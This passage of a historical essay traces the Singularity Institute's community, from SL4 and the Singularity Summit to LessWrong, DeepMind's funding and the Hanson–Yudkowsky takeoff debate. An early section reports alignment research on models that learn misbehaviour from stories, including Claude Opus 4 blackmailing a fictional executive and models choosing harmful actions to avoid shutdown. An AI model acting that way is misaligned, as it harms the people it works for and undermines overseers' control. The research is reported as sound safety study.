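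In *Zendegi*, Egan portrays the project's supporters as vain and its plan as a waste of money that could have paid for real neuroscience. This must have hurt more than mockery from an outsider, because members of the community loved Egan's books and he had imagined software minds more carefully than almost any other novelist. He didn't exaggerate the plan much, since Yudkowsky had planned in 2001 for a hard takeoff just as fast. But the novel can't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, because Egan chose to make the project fail, just as James Cameron chose to make Skynet attack. Yudkowsky had made this point about fiction in 2007.

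### Machines that learn from stories

None of these writers planned for AIs to learn from their work. Language models learn from text that includes novels, plot summaries of *The Terminator* and essays about why AIs will be dangerous. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to what he called self-fulfilling misalignment. A model that has learned from many accounts of AIs turning on people may predict that an AI will behave that way, and may behave that way itself when its developers tell it that it is an AI.

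Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that recent models misbehave in ways suspiciously similar to what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. In the last case, both the institute's essays and Hollywood would be partly to blame. Transformer also describes a 2025 case that involved research rather than fiction. During training, Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published experiments.

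*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), changing only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including mentions of villains such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from ordinary text with about 1 per cent invented documents added; one set showed AIs behaving badly and the other showed them behaving well. These documents included news articles, research papers, science-fiction passages and film plots.

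The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful for staying in control or avoiding shutdown. They had written the invented documents around one set of questions and kept a second set, drawn from a textbook, separate. The table shows the percentage of situations in which each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Questions matched to the documents | Separate questions |
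|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model trained on ordinary text showed no strong preference for harmful actions. The extra documents about bad AIs made little difference, and none on the separate questions. Examples of good AIs had a far larger effect. After both models were trained further as chat assistants and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one given good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because both the filter and the invented documents covered other kinds of writing.

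The effect was much weaker in a larger model. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. All copies then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In realistic tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In one set of chat tests, the copy trained on bad documents behaved better than the one trained on good documents. OpenAI suggests that any reading about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more noticeable to a model and so help it learn to behave well later.

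### Teaching Claude with stories

Anthropic investigated because Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs of its test with the fictional executive. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that it had mostly failed to cover the situation. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test put the model in charge of an e-mail account. They argue that Claude, lacking relevant training, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story would. This explanation fits the results of a related test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI character was not named Claude.

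Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change the model's expectations. They had an AI write plainly fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the tests. The researchers trained a base model (one that has not yet learned to be an assistant) on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat transcripts. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often than one given only the chat training.

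A larger experiment combined such stories with documents explaining the constitution, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. To see what fiction added, the researchers wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which an AI sets healthy boundaries, handles criticism calmly and thinks through its decisions. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

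Conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma gave the best results and were a more efficient method than stories. Just 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehaviour to around 1 per cent. Direct training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced it only from 22 to 15 per cent, though the rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also included good ethical reasoning.

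Anthropic told the public that the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The experiments support this only indirectly. They show that good stories help, but this doesn't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail. A proper test would require training a model like Claude without the stories about evil machines and putting it through the same experiments. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closest, and its modest improvement makes some influence plausible. Claude could also have learned to blackmail from stories about people, such as employees who know their boss's secret and are about to lose their jobs.

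*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories with no machines in them can change how an AI assistant behaves. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories about one person asking another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responds to an insult by staying friendly and giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations on subjects the stories didn't cover, such as home safety and medicine. The model never gave harmful advice to polite users, but when the user became rude it did so in 16 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.9 per cent for a model trained only on harmless stories.

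The model picked up habits mainly from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, when someone told characters not to do something, helpful ones began talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The trained assistant was more likely to talk about bees. HAL is courteous and competent until he starts killing the crew, so if this holds for the much larger body of text that models first learn from, he may be a worse influence than the Terminator, though nobody has tested that comparison.

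Some enthusiasts have tried to give AIs better role models by generating large numbers of stories. For the project behind *Silicon Morality Plays*, AI programs wrote thousands of novels about good AIs, taking many of their plots from older popular fiction and adding random clichés from the website TV Tropes for variety. *Special Persona Training* describes a second collection of 40,000 stories, each about 10,000 words long, about angelic beings who always help humanity, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. The researchers trained a model on these stories and told it that it was one of the beings. This worked to some extent, but plain, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good seemed to work better. The project's author became more pessimistic about using fiction to give an AI a character.

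Later training can also undo such lessons. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers of trading ships who follow a charter of fair principles even when it costs them money. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the two choices later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In ordinary conversation, this second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first.

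## Mailing lists, conferences and blogs

The campaign around *I, Robot* was aimed at the moviegoing public and had little lasting effect. The institute had more success with smaller audiences who were willing to read, argue or travel. It reached them through the SL4 mailing list, an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

### SL4

Yudkowsky's list carried its first message on 6 February 2000, almost six months before he helped to found the institute. SL4 is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had invented to describe how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. In outline, the levels are:

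- Level 0 is the technology most people already live with, such as cars and television.
- Level 1 covers near novelties such as virtual reality and living to a hundred.
- Level 2 covers the staples of science fiction, such as travel between planets and extensive genetic engineering.
- Level 3 covers nanotechnology, human-level AI and uploading, the usual subjects of the Extropians.
- Level 4 is the Singularity and the end of life as we know it.

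Yudkowsky explained on another list that his scale of future shock levels was supposed to measure what people could "take in stride", not what they knew about. He put New Age believers at about minus three, because pyramids still impressed them. According to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, readers have probably found their own level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. The notice added that the institute was not endorsing any level as correct.

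A longtime member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" above their own. The SL4 mailing list was for people who needed no gradual introduction to such ideas. This saved time, but the shock-level scale measures how calmly people react to an idea, not how accurately they judge it. People can be calm about the Singularity because they have thought it through or because all their friends expect it, and others can easily mistake a critic's sound objection for shock.

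Yudkowsky personally approved every subscriber to SL4's forerunner, a list for "Singularitarians" that opened in April 1999. In *LIST* (1999), he wrote that strangers could qualify by sending him their intended first post or a reason why he should be "begging you to join". SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002, on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), Yudkowsky warned newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. Members preferred advanced subjects to repeating the basics.

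The archives show that Ben Goertzel, Nick Bostrom, Michael Wilson and Wei Dai wrote to the list. Dai's history is typical of the most committed members. He posted to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

### What SL4 argued about

In the spring of 2001, members discussed whether to build a seed AI as open-source software, how the public would react to the Singularity, and how the institute should handle the press. A longtime member recalls in a memoir that the main question in the early years was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the member.

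In May 2003 Bill Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a long attack on the institute's plans (Hibbard, 2003). Yudkowsky had trusted the cleverest researchers to make their AI Friendly, but Hibbard argued that the decision would belong to corporations, which would give their machines the goal of profit, and to governments, which would seek political and military power. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' five-thousand-dollar machines. He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor it.

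Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no advocate of regulation had been able to do so. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the danger of unregulated AI, not on confidence that he knew how to regulate it. Hibbard later posted a draft rule at the institute's request. Yudkowsky's question was reasonable, since a call for regulation is not a policy. But Hibbard was right about who would own the machines, as the data centres of the 2020s showed.

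Members also debated designs, including an "Oracle", a superintelligence that would only answer questions. In December 2005 Wilson said he thought it looked much easier to build than anything Yudkowsky had proposed, but still tremendously dangerous, because whoever asked it for a plan would carry the plan out. He called the idea of making one generally available "hopelessly naive". Bostrom replied that he had no settled opinion, but that it seemed simpler to specify a limited task than "humanity's extrapolated volition". His example of such a task was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask for a cancer drug, or for advice on building a more ambitious AI. He agreed that a foolish owner might ask dangerous questions, but thought such a person would otherwise build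 an unsafe AI directly.

This exchange shows the list at its best. Bostrom conceded that someone would first need safe rules to stop the Oracle from turning the universe into computers to improve its answer. But that was most of the original problem, and nobody on the list knew how to solve it. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, another message to SL4, Yudkowsky split the problem into four tasks:

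1. Define a class of properties that a self-improving machine can provably keep.
2. Build a machine that proves it will keep such a property.
3. Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into such a property.
4. "Intend something good."

Members rarely used equations, though some wanted to. In February 2009 Johnicholas Hines, in *simplistic models of capability growth*, asked people to state their assumptions about self-improvement precisely enough to compare. In the simplest model he offered, each unit of effort adds the same amount of capability:

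growth in capability per year = *k* × effort

If capability starts at 100, *k* is 1 and effort is 10 units a year, capability grows steadily to 200 after ten years and 300 after twenty, with no explosion. If the machine instead does the work itself, so that effort is always a tenth of its capability, growth starts at the same rate but capability reaches about 272 after ten years and 739 after twenty. The disagreement is therefore about how effort and *k* change as the machine improves, and SL4 members had not settled it after nine years of argument.

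Yudkowsky also gave a persuasive demonstration in 2002 and 2005, the "AI box" conversations. He played a confined AI, and three opponents in turn agreed to release it. But he withheld the transcripts, so nobody else could judge how far the result would apply to a real machine.

SL4 demanded a lot from its members and gave the institute a place to test its ideas on hostile readers, but it did not supply the brilliant programmers Yudkowsky was looking for. Most of the people it attracted already cared about the subject. Dai, for example, writes in *everything-list and the Singularity* that he had been interested in the Singularity since before 1998, when he started his own mailing list.

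### The Singularity Summit

The Summit was much less demanding for its audience. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel started it, and the first was a one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Its fourteen speakers included Bostrom, Eric Drexler and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a race across the Mojave Desert the year before. The organisers also invited sceptics. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, seriously doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben had written a book against using technology to remake human beings.

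| Year | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter, Bill McKibben |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, Stephen Omohundro, Peter Norvig of Google |
| 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner of Intel, the journalist John Horgan |
| 2009 | New York | Robin Hanson, the philosopher David Chalmers, the physicist Stephen Wolfram |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis, the magician James Randi |
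| 2011 | New York | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, David Ferrucci of IBM |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Vernor Vinge, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker |

The institute's tax returns list $295,000 in fees for 2012. At a guessed average ticket price of $400, that would be about 740 paying visitors. Many more people would have seen the newspaper coverage.

Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits and Yudkowsky at five. They agreed that machines would surpass people but not on much else, and in 2007 Yudkowsky tried to explain the difference. He distinguished three schools of thought that used the word "Singularity":

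- Accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil, is the view that technology follows smooth exponential curves. Forecasters can extend these curves to date future events, and Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was about 2045.
- The event horizon is Vinge's view that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable.
- The intelligence explosion is Good's argument, which implies no date.

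These claims don't fit together well. If Kurzweil's curves can be used to predict life after 2045, then Vinge is wrong that no one can predict what follows the Singularity. The claims also have different consequences for safety. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines over decades, so they would have time to correct mistakes. If a single machine improved itself in a few days, the outcome would depend on the goals it had at the start. A visitor to the Summit could therefore hear on the same day that the Singularity was on schedule and would make us nearly immortal, and that it would kill us unless someone solved a problem that was still open.

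Some well-informed people missed the distinction. Horgan, who spoke at the Summit in 2008, interviewed Yudkowsky for a video website that year. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recalled that the interview "didn't go well" because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. If a science journalist who spoke at the Summit could make this mistake, much of the audience probably did too.

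The institute put up with the confusion because Kurzweil was far more famous than anyone on its staff, and the Summit made money. One supporter, Joshua Fox, was pleased when the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. According to Timelines, he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" and suited its new owner better. But Singularity University did not keep up the Summit's tradition. Amy Willey Labenz, executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012, later organised several of the effective altruists' EA Global conferences, which took over some of the Summit's role.

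### Teaching people to reason

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes Yudkowsky's frustration with SL4 members who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, but by this account he failed. The longtime member remembers that his own attempts at simple Bayesian reasoning exasperated Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky wrote a whole guide to it.

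*An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003) begins with the problem of how likely it is that a woman has breast cancer if she tests positive at a routine screening. One per cent of the women screened have the disease. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, as do about 950 of the 9,900 without it. The probability is therefore 80 ÷ 1,030, or about 7.8 per cent, though most doctors guess between 70 and 80 per cent.

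Yudkowsky thought people made a similar mistake about AI. The doctors notice the vivid evidence and ignore how rare the disease is, much as someone who has seen *The Matrix* ignores how many other futures are possible. If trained professionals could get a problem with three numbers so wrong, he had little hope of persuading people of a long argument about machines nobody had built. He withdrew from SL4 for a time to work on the theory himself. When this went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the skills he thought AI safety researchers would need. According to LessWrong's history, he planned to continue until a community could find and train researchers without him.

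Yudkowsky did most of this teaching on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in November 2006. The two were its main writers. Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of essays there on probability, evolution, self-deception, physics, the meaning of words and AI. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, where any member could publish and readers voted on posts. For the first two months he asked people not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence, so that the site would not become another SL4.

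The strategy assumed that people who reasoned well would tend to agree with Yudkowsky about AI. Hanson was a counterexample. He understood probability at least as well as Yudkowsky, and they had both been writing on Overcoming Bias for two years when they debated the intelligence explosion there in late 2008, but neither persuaded the other. Training in probability helps people avoid certain errors, but it can't supply missing evidence about how fast a machine would improve. The longtime member who wrote about SL4 was also disappointed by the rationalists he later met in Berkeley. He thought they said the right things, but that many were bad at acting on them.

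LessWrong was a much better way to recruit people. In late 2009 the institute advertised its fellowships on the site in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, and that year it described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". It did not say how many of its fellows had come from the site, but it had little reason to exaggerate, and individual cases support the description. Luke Muehlhauser wrote for LessWrong before he joined the staff, and Brandon Reinhart was a reader before he became a donor. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story brought in others.

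The institute also tried to teach people to think clearly, which could help prevent an AI disaster only indirectly. When GiveWell (2011) asked the staff for a list of everything the institute was doing, they began with Michael Vassar's "Persistent Problems Group", a planned panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on subjects such as diet. The staff hoped the panel would prove that "skill at making sense of the world" existed. They also mentioned that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality.

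LessWrong was busiest from 2011 to 2013. By 2015 it had a fraction of its former activity, according to the EA Forum, though it recovered after a new team rebuilt the site in 2017. During the quiet years, readers formed local groups and started their own blogs. One longtime member thinks this strengthened the community, because members could no longer rely on Yudkowsky to lead them.

### An address at Oxford

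Bostrom signed his message about the Oracle as "Director, Future of Humanity Institute". He had founded the institute (FHI) a month earlier, in November 2005, as part of Oxford University's philosophy faculty and of a new school for research on the problems of the century. His staff later included Anders Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians' list, and the philosopher Toby Ord. FHI sponsored Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong, and Hanson was one of its research associates.

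The institute and FHI shared many ideas and several people, but FHI's audience did not have to join a mailing list or read hundreds of essays. FHI's researchers wrote for academic journals, where other philosophers could cite them without explaining the term "Singularitarian". FHI also produced more than the institute. Between 2008 and 2010 its researchers published 22 journal articles and 34 chapters in academic books, held a conference on global catastrophes and advised several governments.

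FHI's research was broader than the Singularity Institute's, covering pandemics, nuclear war, human enhancement and the puzzle of why we see no aliens. One FHI researcher wrote on LessWrong that he was more worried about AI than his colleagues were, and probably about as worried as the institute's staff. He suspected this was because AI had first drawn him to the work and because he spent much more time on LessWrong than his colleagues did. This suggests that the site affected how people ranked dangers, although someone already worried about AI would also have had more reason to read it.

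Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after what the institute's staff called "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty. By then researchers at several universities were working on the same subjects.

### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, was involved in this community for years. In October 2009 he spoke on the subject to about fifty people at a transhumanist meeting in London. His final slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009) wrote in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the scenario deserved a lot of attention.

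Legg shared Yudkowsky's worry but disagreed with his plan. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, he argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss something important. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on finishing the theory first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching AGI faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

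In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build general AI. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that August's Summit, where Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who became an investor. This account comes from Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, as retold in *Book Review* on the website Millicosm. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took AGI seriously.

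The evidence that DeepMind met its early backer through the Summit is therefore good. Whether the company would have existed without the Summit is less clear. Legg had been thinking about AGI since about the time SL4 began, and he and Hassabis would have looked for money elsewhere, but there were few places to look. Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's work, and by late 2012 he had declined to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. An ordinary investor in 2010 might well have refused because the investment was too contrarian.

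DeepMind was an awkward success for the institute, which had helped to launch a leading AGI company without solving the problem it considered essential. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg brought his concerns with him, and in a 2011 interview for LessWrong he named AI as his number one risk for the century. He told TIME that at DeepMind he would raise the subject of AGI and its dangers with people to see how they reacted, because many found it "completely bonkers". People still dispute whether the company has done more to make AI safer or to speed up its development, a question Legg discussed in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

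### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn grew up in Soviet-occupied Estonia, studied physics and became rich from Skype. In May 2011, a few months after he had matched other people's gifts to the institute, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky questioned him about the institute by phone. The edited transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), is the clearest evidence that the institute changed what an important donor did.

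Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which it was the first group to bring to his attention. He valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread these ideas. He put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill us at ten per cent or more, and compared his attitude to that of a terminally ill person looking for a cure. In a later e-mail he supported a point by linking to one of Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong.

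Tallinn's account is strong evidence because he was describing his own recent change of mind and had checked the text himself. He also said that the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing, so he wasn't just flattering it. The transcript doesn't show whether the essays, the Summit or a conversation persuaded him, but all three came from the same small group.

Tallinn went on to fund much of the field. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and in 2014 the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark, who had spoken at the same Summit. He also bought about one per cent of DeepMind, though he has corrected people who say he was in its first round of funding.

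Dario Amodei, then a young scientist, also took part in the 2011 call. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, unconvinced, replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions meant to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Ten years later he was running Anthropic, a new AI company whose stated purpose was safety, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment. The call shows that the two knew of each other's views early on, but not that the institute's arguments led Amodei to found the company.

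### Bostrom's book

*Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, brought the argument to far more readers than any of the institute's own publications did. It was a bestseller, and business leaders and scientists who had never heard of SL4 discussed it in public.

Bostrom had published a paper on the arrival of superintelligence two years before SL4 began, so his interest in the subject did not come from the mailing lists. Their influence is easier to see in the book's contents. One chapter compares Oracles with machines that carry out commands and machines that act on their own, continuing the discussion Bostrom had with Wilson in 2005. Another examines Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at length. Without the lists and the blogs, Bostrom would probably still have written a book about superintelligence, but he would have had fewer proposals to examine, and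 fewer people would have already spent years looking for flaws in them.

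## Objections to the argument and the replies

By the time Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a few well-informed critics had been arguing with the institute for years. Some worked with it at some point, and most agreed that people would eventually build machines smarter than themselves, but they disputed particular steps in its argument. Robin Hanson doubted that one machine could outgrow the rest of the world, and Ben Goertzel doubted that an AI without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone. Bill Hibbard and Richard Loosemore did not believe that a highly intelligent machine would pursue an idiotic goal.

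### One project against the world economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged on their blog, Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly becoming very powerful by improving itself. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that it would carry almost unprecedented risks, and that somebody should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-built AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10.

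Earlier that year, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson had divided economic history into eras of steady growth, each far faster than the one before, so he was not predicting slow change.

| Era | Time for the population or economy to double | Compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast |
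| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast |

If another jump of this size followed, the world economy would double in between three weeks and three months. Hanson gave a week to a month, which is faster than his own figures imply. He thought the most likely cause was a computer copy of a human brain. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could do people's work and was cheap to copy would affect the whole economy at once.

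But he expected many firms to share the gains. Most improvements are small and come from people who build and use things, and an economy has so many parts that improving one hardly affects the total. He also thought ideas had become easier to copy since early life, when one form of organism seems to have eliminated all others. Farming and industry had spread widely and given the winners a much smaller lead over everyone else.

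Hanson's best example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few groups can have had such a lead in a technology so useful for improving itself, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones, and asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

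Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved his team's tools but not their brains. Human brains had kept roughly the same design throughout history, he argued, so past growth was little evidence about a machine that could redesign its own mind. He called this recursion and compared it to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds instead of spending it, except that an AI would also improve the investor.

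He used evolution to argue that better minds don't become steadily harder to design. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If natural selection, which has no foresight, met no barrier on the way to human intelligence, he saw no reason for an intelligent designer to meet one at that level.

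Yudkowsky also had to explain why existing self-improving programs had not already caused an intelligence explosion. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, can optimise itself once and run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain. EURISKO, an AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and stalled. Yudkowsky thought such programs were too weak to keep improving, and that a strong enough one would cause an explosion. He thought any outcome between these two would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he called a "keyhole".

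The keyhole may be wider than he thought. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI's capability *C* starts at 1 and grows each year by 0.1 × *C*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* measures how much existing capability helps with the next improvement. After nineteen years:

- If *a* is 0.5, capability has reached 3.8.
- If *a* is 1, it has reached 6.7.
- If *a* is 1.5, it has reached 400, and the formula gives infinity a year later.

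In this model, every value of *a* between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. Yudkowsky doubted that such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, so his claim that steady growth would require hitting a narrow "keyhole" of conditions was more an intuition than a result.

Hanson made a similar complaint. In a real economy, he wrote, dozens of things speed one another up, yet together they usually produce ordinary exponential growth. He argued that anyone could build a model that shows explosive growth by choosing two of them and leaving out diminishing returns. He granted that evolution had left much to improve, but told Yudkowsky that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you know how to make a car. In his view, the flaws in evolution's designs didn't show how quickly anyone would find the improvements.

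Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when something changes the process of improvement itself, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. Hanson answered that the biggest recent accelerations were farming and industry, and that writing could hardly have caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks and that he hadn't been thinking of farming. Hanson asked why anyone should expect changes of this kind to cause the next acceleration if they hadn't caused the earlier ones.

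Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had tested on many ordinary cases before applying them to a strange one. Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before human beings existed, would have predicted human beings. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have known enough to predict them. This is a real weakness in arguing from trends, but it isn't evidence for any particular break in them.

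Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing on speed. Hanson thought the scenario required a machine to grow by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup> in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that people might need years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that his argument would still work if the growth after that took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of, which meant his case now depended on secrecy as well as recursive self-improvement.

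Much of the remaining dispute was about whether AIs could trade what they learned. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard, because two programs of different design that saw the same apple would store what they learned in effectively different languages. AI programmers of the time rarely bought knowledge from one another and usually let each new program learn from scratch. Hanson replied that young technologies always come in incompatible varieties and then settle on standards. He had some hope for Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than twenty years typing common-sense facts into a database.

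Yudkowsky added that even a shared intelligence explosion could be fatal to people. Human brains can't be upgraded, so humanity would be like a country that nobody could invest in. Hanson expected property rights to protect people, because the machines would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. He thought wages might fall below what people can live on, but anyone who owned even a little land or stock would become rich. This is less comforting for people who own nothing, and it assumes that the machines could never take human property while keeping their own safe.

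Hanson also objected to the institute's remedy. He wrote that many people would regard an attempt to build a machine that took over the world as an act of war, however generous the machine's goals. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted the machine to act on everyone's considered wishes, as he had proposed in 2004, and compared this to cutting a pie into equal shares. But someone would still have to impose this arrangement, and Hanson's complaint was that other people had not been consulted.

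### The debate and the record to 2026

Yudkowsky said in advance that it would count against him if researchers who only partly understood intelligence pushed an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability by their own efforts, which he thought unlikely but possible. This is roughly how companies developed language models, over several years and in public view, with thousands of employees and billions of dollars' worth of chips. The leading companies stayed within months of one another, and most of them used the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. Trade in learned knowledge also turned out to be easy, since programmers routinely download models that others have trained and adapt them.

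Hanson was right about how widely the gains would spread but less accurate about how people would build the machines. Nobody has copied a human brain, and the leading AI systems didn't grow out of Cyc. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, but that is roughly how developers train language models. He also said an AI would have to inherit much of what people already knew, which language models do by learning from text. Yudkowsky was no more accurate about methods, and was scornful of neural networks. But he argued that a machine able to replace a person in one demanding job would be able to learn many others, and the same language models now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

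By late 2026 AI was helping to improve AI. It was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, and progress had sped up. But no company had used this to get far ahead of the others, and the world economy was still growing at about its old rate. This seems closer to Hanson's predictions than to Yudkowsky's. However, Yudkowsky expected the sharp break to come when an AI could do AI research about as well as the people who had built it. The companies were only beginning to reach that point, so the gradual change before it was a poor test of his main claim.

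### Goertzel and the missing argument

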